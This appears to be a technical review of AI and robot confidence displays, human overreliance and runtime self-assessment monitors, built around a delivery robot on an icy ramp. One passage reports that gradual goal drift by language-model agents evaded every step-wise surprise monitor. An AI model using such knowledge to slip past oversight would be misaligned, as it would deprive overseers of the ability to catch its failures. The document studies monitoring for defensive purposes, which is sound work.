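In the first experiment, an overstatement of 10 points raised misuse from 28% to 41% and removed over a third of the gain. Only 26% of the people who saw inflated figures recognized that they were too high. Participants had almost no evidence for judging the figures, though Li and colleagues interpret the result as too much trust in the AI's confidence. Even if participants had seen the right answers, ten tasks would have been too few to judge by, since an AI that is right 80% of the time gets seven or fewer out of ten about a third of the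 time. A dispatcher who sees the same 95% every morning would similarly struggle to tell whether it is too high until failures accumulate.

Telling people that the AI was overconfident reduced misuse to 32%, but disuse rose from 73% to 80% and the gain hardly changed. People had started to distrust the AI's answers as well as its confidence, although the answers were as accurate as before. The explanation may have contributed, because its example of an overconfident AI showed 90% confidence and was right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Participants did learn the AI's actual accuracy on the practice tasks, but anyone who remembered the example better would have discounted its confidence figures too much.

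Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, varied whether the confidence shown with each piece of advice matched its correctness. They gave 184 people 20 five-option logic puzzles. After a first attempt, participants saw advice marked as high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The advice came from a script and was right on ten puzzles. The confidence label was helpful on eight puzzles, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. It was misleading on seven and "medium" on the other five.

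The advice improved accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label was helpful and by 2 points when it was misleading. The experiment shows that people act on the label, since people who follow confident advice and ignore hesitant advice will do well when the label is helpful and badly when it is misleading. Fregosi and colleagues describe the difference as the effect of good and bad calibration, but calibration is a property of many estimates together, and a well-calibrated system sometimes gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

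An omission tends to produce confident wrong answers, such as "yes" to the question about the distributor's contract when the model hasn't seen the definition of "Trademarks". Confident wrong advice persuaded some people whose first answer was right to change it, but more of them kept it. Knowing the answer therefore protects people somewhat, and those with a weak view or none are less protected.

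### Effects on the operator's own confidence

An operator who has information the system lacks can correct the system, but only if they trust that information enough to act on it. The system's confidence may also affect whether they act.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested 208 people on eight claims from fact-checking websites. A language model had judged each claim true or false and given its certainty as a percentage. Participants could read the two documents behind the verdict before deciding whether to use it or do more research. Sun (2026), a coauthor, includes the study in a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, submitted in July.

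The researchers chose claims so that high and low certainty were equally common among the model's right and wrong verdicts, so certainty did not predict accuracy. For example, the model correctly judged as false the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build, but it was only 31% certain.

| | High certainty | Low certainty | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
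| Share who used the verdict | 63% | 47% | 73% | 36% |
| Confidence in own decision (1–7) | 5.88 | 5.63 | 5.82 | 5.68 |

High certainty made people 16 percentage points more likely to use the model's verdict, although that certainty was uninformative in this experiment. It also raised their confidence in their own decisions by about a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale. Their confidence differed by only 0.14 points between right and wrong verdicts, so it depended more on the model's certainty than on whether the model was right. Both effects on confidence are small, and the ratings cover every decision, including decisions to do more research.

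The verdict's correctness had a much larger effect on whether participants used it, at 38 points. Access to the evidence probably explains much of this. About two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. This is encouraging, but the participants read the same documents as the model, so reading them would not have revealed a decisive fact that both left out.

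*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found in a randomized experiment that people's confidence in their own judgment moved toward the AI's, and that the effect could persist after the AI was gone. For most participants, self-confidence became a worse guide to their accuracy. A dispatcher who has seen "95%" every morning might therefore start to doubt a sound judgment that the ramp is too slippery, though nobody has tested this with a hazard the system leaves out.

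People don't always give an AI's confidence so much weight. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI answering questions together, found that confidence did not strongly predict people's decisions to switch, and that its influence depended substantially on the quality of the explanation. The chatbot users who saw a single screenshot also gave confidence indicators little weight. A confidence figure seems to have more influence when people have a decision to make and little other evidence, which is often an operator's situation.

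### The cost of hedging

A simple response to unmodeled factors is to lower every confidence estimate or add a warning to each one. This can reduce overreliance, which is following a system's output when it is wrong, but it can also lead people to reject correct output.

In the photograph experiments, an AI that understated its accuracy by 10 points produced a gain of 6.5 points, about the same as the 7.2 points from one that overstated it by 10. In the logic puzzles, underuse of the advice was the larger problem. Fregosi and colleagues calculated an odds ratio for people whose first answer was wrong and who then saw correct advice. A ratio above 1 means that more of them kept the wrong answer than adopted the right one. It was 0.53 when the advice had high confidence and 5.96 when it had low confidence.

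In those tasks, following bad advice and rejecting good advice each led to one wrong answer. With a robot, the two mistakes can cost very different amounts. Suppose an on-time delivery earns $5, a failed trip costs $70, and keeping the robot in and sending a courier costs $1. By the earlier formula, the dispatcher should send the robot only if its chance of success is above (70 − 1)/(5 + 70), or 92%. On average, a trip with a 95% chance earns $1.25, and a trip on ice, with a 40% chance, loses $40.

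Over ten mornings, one of them icy, a dispatcher who acts on the display would get these results on average:

| Display | Decision | Result over ten mornings |
|---|---|---|
| 95% every day | Always send | −$28.75 |
| 89.5% every day | Never send | −$10.00 |
| 95% when dry, 40% on ice | Send on dry days only | +$10.25 |

Lowering the figure to the correct yearly average saves $18.75 compared with ignoring the ice. But it leaves the robot idle on nine good mornings, and most of the possible improvement comes from knowing which morning is icy. A general warning such as "conditions may affect this estimate" has the same weakness if it appears every day, because it gives the dispatcher no reason to treat any morning differently.

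In the chatbot experiment, by contrast, trust fell slightly less after a cautious mistake than after a confident one. But the experiment measured how people rated the chatbot, not whether they used its good advice. A display that preserves trust by being cautious is of little use if people ignore it. When a failure could kill someone, it may be reasonable to accept much more underuse, and the formula's threshold rises accordingly.

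### What trials inside the scope can measure

In most of these trials, confidence displays changed what people did. Informative figures improved their decisions, while figures that researchers had made misleading led them to follow bad advice or reject good advice. A display tested only under conditions its estimates account for will therefore tend to look better than it is in use, because the results include the benefits of following it but not the cases where following it is a mistake.

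Suppose researchers in the delivery example test the 95% display only on dry mornings, with dispatchers who would otherwise never send the robot. Following the display gains them $2.25 per trip, because they earn $1.25 instead of losing $1. On an icy morning it costs them $39, because they lose $40 instead of $1. The display therefore does more harm than good if more than about 5% of mornings are icy.

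The trials with wrong figures fill only part of this gap. Li and colleagues and Fregosi and colleagues chose the errors, so participants had no ice to see and no missing definition to look up. Their results apply best to an operator who cannot notice the omission. An operator who can see the hazard might do much better, or might assume that the system has allowed for it.

A later study, *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, put robots in surroundings that their models had not predicted. But its experiments tested the software, and its work with a human supervisor was a small demonstration, not a controlled comparison of operators. Lab tasks are also short, whereas the officers of the *Royal Majesty* relied on a false position for more than a day. The closest existing test is still the condition whose results Conlon and colleagues did not report separately.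 In that condition, people watched a robot wander off its planned route after seeing a confidence estimate calculated as if it would follow the plan.

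## Detecting that an assumption has failed during operation

The faulty robot in the grid study kept the same confidence label throughout each task because the software computed it before the robot set off. Software can instead keep checking during a task whether the conditions behind an estimate still hold. Some methods test assumptions that designers have written down, and others look for unexpected events or inputs.

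### Assumption-alignment tracking

The most direct method starts with designers listing what each of a robot's algorithms assumes about the sensors, the motors and the surroundings, as Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023) propose in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*. One of their robots navigates using an overhead camera. Its mapping algorithm assumes that the images are up to date and that nothing but the robot is blue. Its path planner assumes that obstacles stay where they are, and its controller assumes that the robot moves straight when it drives forward.

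The designers then write an assumption checker for each item. Since they may have missed some assumptions and can't easily test others, they also write *progress checkers*, which measure how well the task is going, for instance by the robot's average speed.

The checkers produce new readings at every time step. The software smooths each assumption checker's readings so that one false alarm has little lasting effect:

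fₜ = 0.3 fₜ₋₁ + 0.7 vₜ

where vₜ is the new reading and fₜ is the smoothed value. A single reading of 1 among zeros counts as 0.7 at once and as about 0.02 three steps later.

The smoothed values are then used to correct the planner's forecast. If R is the remaining time that the planner expects when every assumption holds, and t is the time already spent, then

predicted total time = t + ηR

The factor η comes from recorded runs, including some in which assumptions failed. The software finds the moments in these records when the checkers' readings were most like the current ones, and looks up how long each run then took compared with the planner's forecast. Closer matches get more weight. The probability of success is the total weight of the matches that predict arrival before the deadline.

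Suppose the delivery robot is 4 minutes into a trip with a 20-minute limit, and the planner expects 10 more minutes. The three closest matches have η values of 1.1, 1.5 and 2, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The predicted total times are therefore 15, 19 and 24 minutes. The first two are within the limit, so the probability of success is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. The software has learned the effect of a violated assumption from experience, so it doesn't need a model of the cause.

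### Three robots and some sudden changes

Cao and colleagues tested the method on three tasks:

| Task | Training runs | Test runs | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot drives to its charger | 82 | 82, in different mazes | Camera noise or distortion, wheel speed or drift |
| Simulated robot crosses a grid, sometimes moving the wrong way | 1,650, with at most one wrong belief about the grid | 1,500, with two wrong beliefs | Walls, available moves, chance of a wrong move, rewards |
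| Real robot arm arranges nine blocks within 5 minutes | 30 | 30 | Camera color and brightness |

In the charger task, runs with more assumption violations per unit of time took longer, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89 in the four mazes. By halfway through the allowed time, the estimates separated successes from failures well in all three tasks. This happened much earlier for the charger robot and the arm, whose cameras show the whole scene, than for the grid robot, which senses only its immediate surroundings. Early in a run, assumption checkers were more informative than progress checkers.

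The researchers also changed conditions partway through some runs. When they added camera noise after a minute, the assumption checkers reacted immediately and the estimate based on them fell. An estimate based only on progress took much longer to fall because the robot had been doing well until then.

Detecting that an assumption has failed is not enough to correct the confidence estimate. In one run, the researchers gave the robot's wheels a drift more than twice as strong as any in the training runs. The checkers detected the violations, but the software kept predicting that the robot would arrive on time, presumably because the closest matches in its records were runs with milder drift.

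In the grid task, the researchers added walls, which the robot later began to hit repeatedly. No assumption checker covered collisions, so the assumption-based estimate took about seven steps to respond. A progress checker did count collisions, so the progress-based estimate fell sharply. In the block task, a person moved each block just before the arm could grasp it. The checker for moving objects did not work, and the assumption-based estimate predicted success throughout. Within 30 to 40 seconds, the progress-based estimate predicted failure. These are individual runs, so they illustrate how the method can fail but not how often.

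The method also takes a lot of work to build. For the charger robot, the self-assessment took over 2,700 lines of code, compared with about 1,100 for the algorithms that drove the robot. Cao and colleagues found that much smaller sets of checkers worked nearly as well once a tenth of the mission was complete, because one fault often triggers several checkers. But the test faults all involved the camera or the wheels, so this result doesn't show which checkers could safely be left out for other faults.

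### Judging the assessment itself

A follow-up by Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, added a model that estimates whether the original prediction of success or failure is right. The new model uses four inputs: how closely current readings match past ones, the probability the original model gave its prediction, the share of the predicted total time that has passed, and the share of the task that is complete.

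The additional model reduced calibration error from 9.2% to 0.7% in the charger task and from 24.4% to 2.6% for the robot arm. But rescaling the original probabilities with a fitted curve reduced it to 0.7% and 1.8%, so the additional model was not needed for calibration. The additional model also had higher AUCs, at 0.94 and 0.95 compared with 0.92 and 0.77 for the original model. These AUCs measure different things, because the original model separates successful runs from failed ones and the additional model separates right predictions from wrong ones.

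When the additional model was used alone, with the original model's probability as its only input, its AUC was about 0.57 in both tasks, barely better than guessing. The robot's confidence therefore barely indicated when its prediction was wrong, and the other three inputs supplied most of the useful information.

The input that measures similarity to past runs might have helped with the damaged wheels, since no run in the records was like that one. But it compares only the checkers' readings, so if no checker responds to ice, a run on an icy morning scores as similar to past runs as one on a dry morning.

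### Monitoring surprise

A robot can also compare what happens with what its model predicted, which requires no list of assumptions. Model quality is one of the five factors in machine self-confidence, but Israelsen and colleagues did not give it a detailed implementation. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* proposes one based on the *surprise index*, which adds up the probabilities of all outcomes that the model considered less likely than the one observed:

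SI(e) = Σ π(x), over every outcome x with π(x) < π(e)

Here e is the observed event and π(x) is the probability the model assigned to outcome x. An index of 1 means the event was not surprising, and an index near 0 means it was very surprising. Suppose the model's prediction for the distance a robot travels is a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 10 meters and a standard deviation of 1 meter. The index is 0.32 if the robot travels 9 meters and 0.003 if it travels 7. The software calculates an index for each of the robot's three position coordinates and uses the lowest.

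The event-triggered algorithm uses this index to decide when to recompute confidence:

1. Before the trip, the software simulates the task, reports its confidence and stores the predicted positions.
2. During the trip, it calculates the surprise index every second.
3. If the index falls below a chosen threshold, the software simulates the rest of the task from the robot's current position, including any obstacles it has detected. It then reports the new confidence and stores the new predictions.
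4. Otherwise, it keeps the previous estimate.

The researchers tested the index in simulation and on a real wheeled robot, with 20 runs in each condition. The real robot drove over sandbags, which its model included in one condition and omitted in another. The index was significantly lower when the model omitted them, although the ground was the same. It was also lower when an unexpected cardboard box blocked the route. The index thus measures how well the model matches the surroundings, not how difficult they are.

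### Choosing the threshold

With a threshold of 0, the software never recomputes its confidence during the trip, and with a threshold of 1, it does so almost constantly. In simulated tests of seven thresholds, higher thresholds made the confidence estimate more accurate (the correlation between threshold and error was −0.75), but recomputing took up more of the mission (the correlation between threshold and computing time was 0.86). Calculating the index took 0.003 seconds, while recomputing confidence took 46 seconds. On a 20-minute delivery, calculating the index 1,200 times would take less than 4 seconds, but recomputing confidence after ten false alarms would take nearly 8 minutes.

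False alarms occur even with a perfect model. At a threshold of 0.05, each coordinate would trigger one on 5% of checks, or about once every 20 seconds. A model that predicts a wider spread of positions triggers fewer false alarms but misses more real failures. The threshold tests used a minimum spread of 1 meter so that an overconfident model would not distort the results. With that minimum and a threshold of 0.1, the robot has to be at least 1.6 meters from its predicted position to trigger a new estimate, which is far enough for a delivery robot to go off the side of a narrow ramp.

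Slow changes are especially hard to catch. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tested monitors of language-model agents and found that sudden changes of goal were easier to detect than gradual drift, which evaded every monitor that measured surprise one step at a time. The autopilot on the *Royal Majesty* had a similar weakness. The agent monitors also had to be calibrated for each model. On a different family of models, their AUC was 0.53 before recalibration and 0.89 after.

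A more complicated measure may not work better than a simpler one. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a signal that compares how likely each step is forward and in reverse, and found no advantage over using the forward prediction alone. The paper also warns that false alarms can teach operators to ignore real ones.

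The new estimate may be wrong even after a correct alarm. The robot in the event-triggered tests could recognize the box from its tags and add it to the simulation. A delivery robot that skids but can't recognize ice would simulate the rest of the trip on dry ground, and its confidence might return to 95%. If the software can't identify the cause of a surprise, it would be safer for the robot to stop and alert the dispatcher.

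### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A detector can compare a system's inputs with its training data without waiting for a prediction to fail. Unfamiliar inputs are only weakly linked to wrong outputs, although engineers often treat them as a sign of error. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues tested this link in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), using a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

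They used three monitors. One checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the intended range for a landing. Another looked for unusual brightness, color saturation, entropy (here a measure of an image's complexity) or amount of edges. The last compared the network's internal signals with those recorded when it had been right. The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 ordinary test images, so a monitor that rejected images at random would also find errors in about 20% of those it rejected. The published results imply the following figures:

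| Monitor | Images rejected | Share of rejected images with errors | Undetected errors, as a share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | n/a | 20.2% |
| Intended conditions | 20.5% | 22% | 15.6% |
| Unfamiliar images | 19.1% | 21% | 16.1% |
| Internal signals | 10.6% | 38% | 16.2% |
| All three | 40.8% | 24% | 10.5% |

Using all three monitors roughly halved the number of undetected errors, but mainly by rejecting two-fifths of the images. The error rate among the accepted images was 17.7%, only slightly below the 20.2% for all images. The detector of unfamiliar images was little better than chance at choosing which images to reject, while the monitor of internal signals was much better. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

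The detector of unfamiliar images was more useful when the researchers degraded the images, but its performance depended on the type of damage. In the heaviest fog, it caught 96% of the network's errors, but only by rejecting 95% of all images, and the network was still right on 71% of them. With moderate frosted blur, it caught only about 16% of the errors. The researchers chose a simple detector to illustrate the principle, so a more sophisticated one might do better.

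Results for robots are also modest. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tested five detectors of unfamiliar inputs on a robot-control model that succeeded 40% of the time. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on failures and on successes, was between 0.54 and 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. On real robots, one of the detectors scored between 0.63 and 0.78.

Distribution shift also affects detectors. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) found that detectors calibrated on training data gave nearly twice as many false alarms as intended, because even ordinary inputs had changed slightly since training. When a change leaves the inputs looking the same, as the resistant strain did for the antibiotic classifier, this type of detector cannot detect the change.

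### Uncertainty wrappers

An operator may need a probability rather than an alarm that is only on or off. The *uncertainty wrapper*, developed at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering in Germany, is separate software that estimates the chance that a model's output is wrong. It builds on *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty* (Kläs, 2018), which distinguishes three sources of error. The model may fit its task imperfectly, its input may be poor, or someone may be using the model outside its intended scope.

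*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes how the wrapper works. For a component that recognizes traffic signs, a scope model might use GPS to check that the car is still in the intended country. A quality model looks for problems that can occur within the scope, such as rain or a dirty lens. A decision tree then divides the cases into groups with similar error rates, for example daytime images with heavy rain. The wrapper uses separate test data to set a cautious upper limit on each group's error rate.

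Suppose the component misread 20 of 1,000 signs in heavy rain. The observed error rate is 2%, but the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 2.9%. If the scope model puts the chance that the car is outside the intended country at 1%, and the component always fails there, the combined chance of error is

1 − (1 − 0.029) × (1 − 0.01) = 0.039

or 3.9%. This applies the formula for an unconditional estimate to each case as it arises.

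The groups are easy to understand, but the estimate can change abruptly at their boundaries. A pedestrian at 15.1 meters may fall into a different group from one at 14.9 meters and get a very different estimate. Gerber and colleagues tested five ways to smooth these boundaries on simulated street scenes. Random forests, which average many decision trees, were the most promising by the Brier score. But all five methods were slower and harder to interpret than a single tree, and they made some components of the score worse.

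Most published uses of the wrapper involve images from cars, although *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) extends it to numerical medical data. Like assumption-alignment tracking, the wrapper can account only for what someone has listed. It would raise its estimate of the delivery robot's chance of failure on an icy morning only if the listed factors included temperature or grip.

### Turning failures into checks

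A system can add checks as it gains experience. *iAm.md* (Guarino, Musumeci and colleagues, October 2026) describes a language-model agent that writes control programs for a simulated one-armed robot. When a run reveals an unsupported assumption, the agent revises the program and adds a check that the robot can repeat. These checks stayed in the program when the task changed from placing a drink can on a sofa to moving a cube across a table.

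The agent also reads a document that describes the robot and marks as "unknown" anything nobody could establish. For example, the gripper's software reports success when the fingers reach the right position, but the robot has no sensor to confirm that it is still holding the object, so the document lists this as an unknown. An agent without the document might take the gripper's report as proof that the grasp succeeded.

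The agent produced a working program for the can in 50 minutes when it had the document, but did not manage a single successful grasp in the 110 minutes it was given without it. However, the study compared only one run of each kind, and it tested the document, not how many later failures the accumulated checks would catch.

*RoboAuto* (2026), another system from October, adds a check on the result of each stage of a task. If a stage fails, the robot stops before later actions can hide or worsen the problem. When the records don't explain the failure, the system designs an experiment to find out which physical assumption was wrong.

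Both systems learn from failures, so the first failure has to be tolerable. That is a reasonable requirement in a simulator, but on a campus, a robot's first failure on an icy ramp may destroy the robot or injure a pedestrian.

### The incomplete list

As Israelsen and colleagues objected, designers can't list every assumption. Cao and colleagues accept this and hope that progress checkers will catch much of what the list misses. These checkers monitor consequences, so they don't need a list of causes. They can detect that a robot is late whether ice, a crowd or a flat tire delayed it.

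The best test of this reply comes from a different group. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Teng Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had language-model agents write programs for five kinds of task, including video games and managing a computing service. They asked the agents to state what each program relied on and to write checks for it. They then changed the environment and counted a failure whenever a program's score fell below half its normal level. The table gives the share of failures that went undetected for programs written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

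| Task | Program's own checks | Simple rule about outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (submarine game) | 52% | 7% |
| Kangaroo (platform game) | 55% | 9% |
| Computing service | 64% | 8% |
| Daily reports from several apps | 89% | Not available |

The simple rule raised an alarm when successes fell below half their usual number. In the fifth task, a survival game, the programs' own checks caught all eight failures, while the simple rule missed two. The exact rates are uncertain because there were few programs outside Seaquest.

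A reasonable check can miss a failure. One Seaquest program checked that the number of divers on board rose by one whenever the submarine reached a diver. The researchers then made the divers swim away. The submarine never reached another diver, so the check had nothing to test and never failed, while rescues fell to zero. Software can treat the absence of expected passes as evidence of a failure. When the researchers also tracked how often each check normally passed, the share of undetected Seaquest failures fell from 61% to 15%.

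The agents' instructions also mattered. When the researchers told Codex that it would be called back to make repairs only if a check failed, its new Seaquest programs missed 6% of failures instead of 69%. All 16 programs checked that rescues were still happening. Three open-weight models given a similar explanation for the report task still missed between 84% and 100% of failures.

Monitoring consequences also has limits. The report-writing programs had no way to check whether their reports were correct, so the simple rule had no outcome to count. Outcome checks can also be wrong. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) describes success checkers in robot simulations that can pass a robot that only moves through the right position, or fail one that completes the task by an unexpected route. A broader monitor that watched for any change, good or bad, raised alarms in 52% to 69% of the cases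 where the programs in the first three tasks still worked.

The other limit is that an alarm may come too late. For repeated tasks with small losses, a late alarm can be good enough. In simulated ten-day deployments of failing programs, raising an alarm when daily success halved, then repairing the program, preserved 82% of normal output, compared with about 35% without an alarm. But if the first failure is a robot falling onto a pedestrian, an alarm afterward can only help prevent later injuries.

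### Three icy mornings

The amount of warning each method gives the delivery robot depends on how the ice first affects the robot. In one hypothetical case, the designers have listed "no ice" as an assumption and fitted a thermometer to test it. In a second, nobody has listed ice, but the wheels slip slightly on the path before the robot reaches the ramp. In a third, nobody has listed ice and the path is dry, so the first slip sends the robot off the ramp.

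| Method | Monday: listed | Tuesday: unlisted, with early slips | Wednesday: unlisted, no early slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption checkers | Warning before departure | Warning if a checker for wheel speed or drift reacts | No warning |
| Surprise monitor | No warning until the robot slips | Warning if the slips move the robot far enough from its predicted position | Alarm during the fall |
| Detector of unfamiliar inputs | Warning if it uses the temperature and cold days were rare in training | Warning if it uses wheel data | No warning |
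| Uncertainty wrapper | Higher chance of error before departure | Higher chance of error if grip is one of its factors | No warning |
| Checks from past failures | Warning if an earlier failure led to a check for ice | Warning if an earlier failure led to a check for slipping | No warning the first time |
| Progress checkers | No warning until the robot falls behind | Warning if the slips delay it enough | Alarm after the fall |

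On Monday, the methods that use a list work best because they can act before the robot leaves. On Tuesday, a surprise monitor or progress checker can make up for an item missing from the list if the slips are large and early enough. On Wednesday, no method gives a useful warning, and adjusting the thresholds wouldn't help because the data contain no sign of ice before the fall.

The robot could sometimes create such a sign. If it braked gently at the foot of every ramp and measured how far it slid, it would detect poor grip before the climb, whether the cause was ice, wet leaves or spilled oil. The designers would have to realize that the robot depends on grip, but they would not have to list everything that could reduce it.

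## Reporting what an estimate covers and allowing for the rest

When ice gives no sign before the robot reaches the ramp, no monitor can warn the dispatcher in time. The dispatcher could still go and look, but a display that reads "95% confident" gives no reason to. The same planner could support a fuller report:

| Part of the report | Text on the display |
|---|---|
| Estimate | 95% chance of arriving on time if the paths are clear and dry |
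| Left out | Ice, snow, wet leaves, paths closed since the last map update |
| Void if | There is ice anywhere on the route |
| Checked this morning | Battery and wheels. Nobody has checked the library ramp. |
| Modeled | Route, battery charge, wheel speed, usual number of pedestrians |
| Past record | 6 of the last 200 trips failed for reasons outside the model. Allowing for these, the chance is about 92%. |

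The planner still calculates only the 95% figure. The engineers who chose its variables can supply most of the other lines, and the last one comes from the trip log.

To compare the two displays, take the earlier prices ($5 earned for an on-time delivery, $70 lost on a failed trip, $1 for a courier), at which a dispatcher who always sends the robot loses $28.75 over ten mornings, one of them icy. Let r be the share of icy mornings on which the fuller report leads the dispatcher to use a courier, and f the share of dry mornings on which it does so needlessly. Then

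result over ten mornings = −28.75 + 39r − 20.25f

A dispatcher who always looks at the ramp and acts on what is there has r = 1 and f = 0, and gains $10.25. When f is zero, the report is better than never using the robot if r is above 0.48. If the list of omissions makes the dispatcher nervous enough to cancel on a fifth of dry mornings, r must be above 0.58. So a scope statement is useful only if people act on it in the right cases, and a study that measures only whether it lowers trust can't show whether they do.

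### Two scales instead of one

The fuller report gives a probability and, separately, how well supported it is. Other fields have tried this for decades, because the same probability can rest on very different amounts of evidence. An analyst may give a candidate a 50% chance of winning because careful research shows an even race, or because the analyst knows nothing about the race.

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales for Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) authors. *Likelihood* is a probability, expressed in seven standard terms. *Confidence* has five levels, from "very low" to "very high", and depends on the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and on how much experts agree (low, medium or high). Authors are not supposed to treat confidence as a probability.

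US intelligence agencies follow a similar rule, Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). It also has seven probability bands, but they differ from the IPCC's:

| IPCC term | Probability | ICD 203 term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
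| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

Several of the other rules are also relevant to the robot. IPCC authors may omit the confidence level beside a probability only if it is high or very high, so a probability given alone implies at least high confidence. By that convention, a bare "95%" on an icy morning would be misleading even if every calculation behind it were correct. When one finding depends on another, the authors must assess the certainty of each separately. The guidance also warns that experts tend to underestimate structural uncertainty, which comes from an incomplete understanding of the system.

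The intelligence directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. They have to state any assumption that an argument depends on and explain what follows if the assumption is wrong. Where appropriate, they should also name signs that would change the judgment. A dispatcher's report in this style might read: "The robot will very likely arrive on time. We have low confidence in this judgment because nobody has checked the ramp. We assume the ground is dry, and on ice the robot would probably fail."

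### Whether readers keep the scales apart

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018) argue in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* that "confidence" combines three things: how reliable the evidence is, how far reasonable people disagree, and how much the estimate might change with further study. They tested whether these matter to decision makers by giving 223 national security professionals three short scenarios. In one, analysts put the chance that hostages were in a certain compound at either 60% or 75%. The text also randomly described each kind of confidence as good or poor.

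The probability, how much the analysts disagreed and how much the estimate could change each affected participants' support for acting. The effect of reliable evidence narrowly missed statistical significance. How much the estimate could change had the largest effect on whether participants wanted to wait. When the analysts largely agreed, support for gathering more information averaged 5.19 on a seven-point scale if the estimate could change substantially and 4.31 if it could not.

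This is encouraging for the dispatcher, whose estimate could change a lot after a one-minute look at the ramp. But the experiment measured people's support for decisions, not what they thought the probability was. Someone who reads "75%, with little reliable evidence" and privately lowers it to 60% would also have responded to both pieces of information.

There is evidence that readers do something like this. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, asked IPCC authors what range of probabilities they would give for phrases such as "likely, with medium confidence". Compared with "high confidence", "medium confidence" made the ranges wider and moved them toward 50%. Even among these authors, the ranges for "likely" fell within the official band only 50% of the time with high confidence and 18% with medium confidence. For "very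 unlikely", the figures were 42% and 20%. The test was strict, since a range of 60% to 80% for "likely" counted as wrong because the band starts at 66%.

Their reading has some basis. If "likely" is conditional on a model that may be inadequate, moving it toward 50% gives a rough unconditional estimate. But if "likely" already allows for the model's weaknesses, the same adjustment counts the doubt twice. Readers need to know which kind of probability they have, and a confidence level doesn't make that clear.

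Intelligence analysts have the same difficulty. A National Intelligence University paper (2024), written in 2019, gives "almost certainly" combined with "low confidence" as an example of a nonsensical judgment, but Friedman and Zeckhauser describe a real case much like it. In 2007, the CIA director told President Bush that a Syrian reactor was of course part of a weapons program, but that he had only low confidence because analysts could not find the program's other parts. Background knowledge made the conclusion seem nearly certain although there was little direct evidence, and Bush decided not to strike.

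Officials introduced the rule separating the two sentences after senior readers complained, but it did not end the confusion. According to the National Intelligence University, agencies kept issuing new and revised guidance for years afterward, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" confidence by default. A label that hardly varies has the same weakness as a display that shows 95% every day.

For the robot, giving two probabilities with their conditions seems clearer than giving one probability and a confidence label. "95% if the paths are dry, about 92% allowing for everything else" leaves readers less room to adjust the number themselves. However, none of these studies tested that format.

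### Allowing for omitted causes from a track record

The 92% comes from the log. Six failures from outside causes in 200 trips is a rate of 3%. If such causes strike regardless of how well the trip would otherwise have gone, then

P(arrives on time) = 0.95 × (1 − 0.03) = 0.9215

This is the total-probability formula with its second term set to zero, because the 3% counts only trips that failed. The log must record why each trip failed, so that failures the planner already simulates, and so includes in its 5%, are not counted twice.

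The adjustment brings the estimate almost down to the 92% at which sending the robot stops being worthwhile, and it cuts the advantage over a courier from $2.25 to about 11 cents. Because the record includes only six failures, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is wide, from about 1.1% to 6.4%, which puts the chance of arrival anywhere from 89% to 94%. That range includes 92%, so the record isn't enough to decide whether to send the robot, and the dispatcher has good reason to look at the ramp.

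Suppose instead that the log shows no failures from outside causes. The rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of n trips without such a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 200 clean trips, the rate of failure from outside causes could be as high as 1.5%, and the robot's chance of arrival as low as 93.6%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 300 clean trips, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000. If an engineer improves the planner until it shows 99.9%, 200 clean trips are too few to support that figure as the robot's chance of arrival on a real campus.

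The bound is a cautious limit, not a best guess. For routine parcels, a dispatcher might prefer (0 + 1)/(200 + 2), or about 0.5%, which is the average rate to expect after the 200 trips if every rate seemed equally plausible before the first. The bound is better suited to a claim that the robot is safe near pedestrians.

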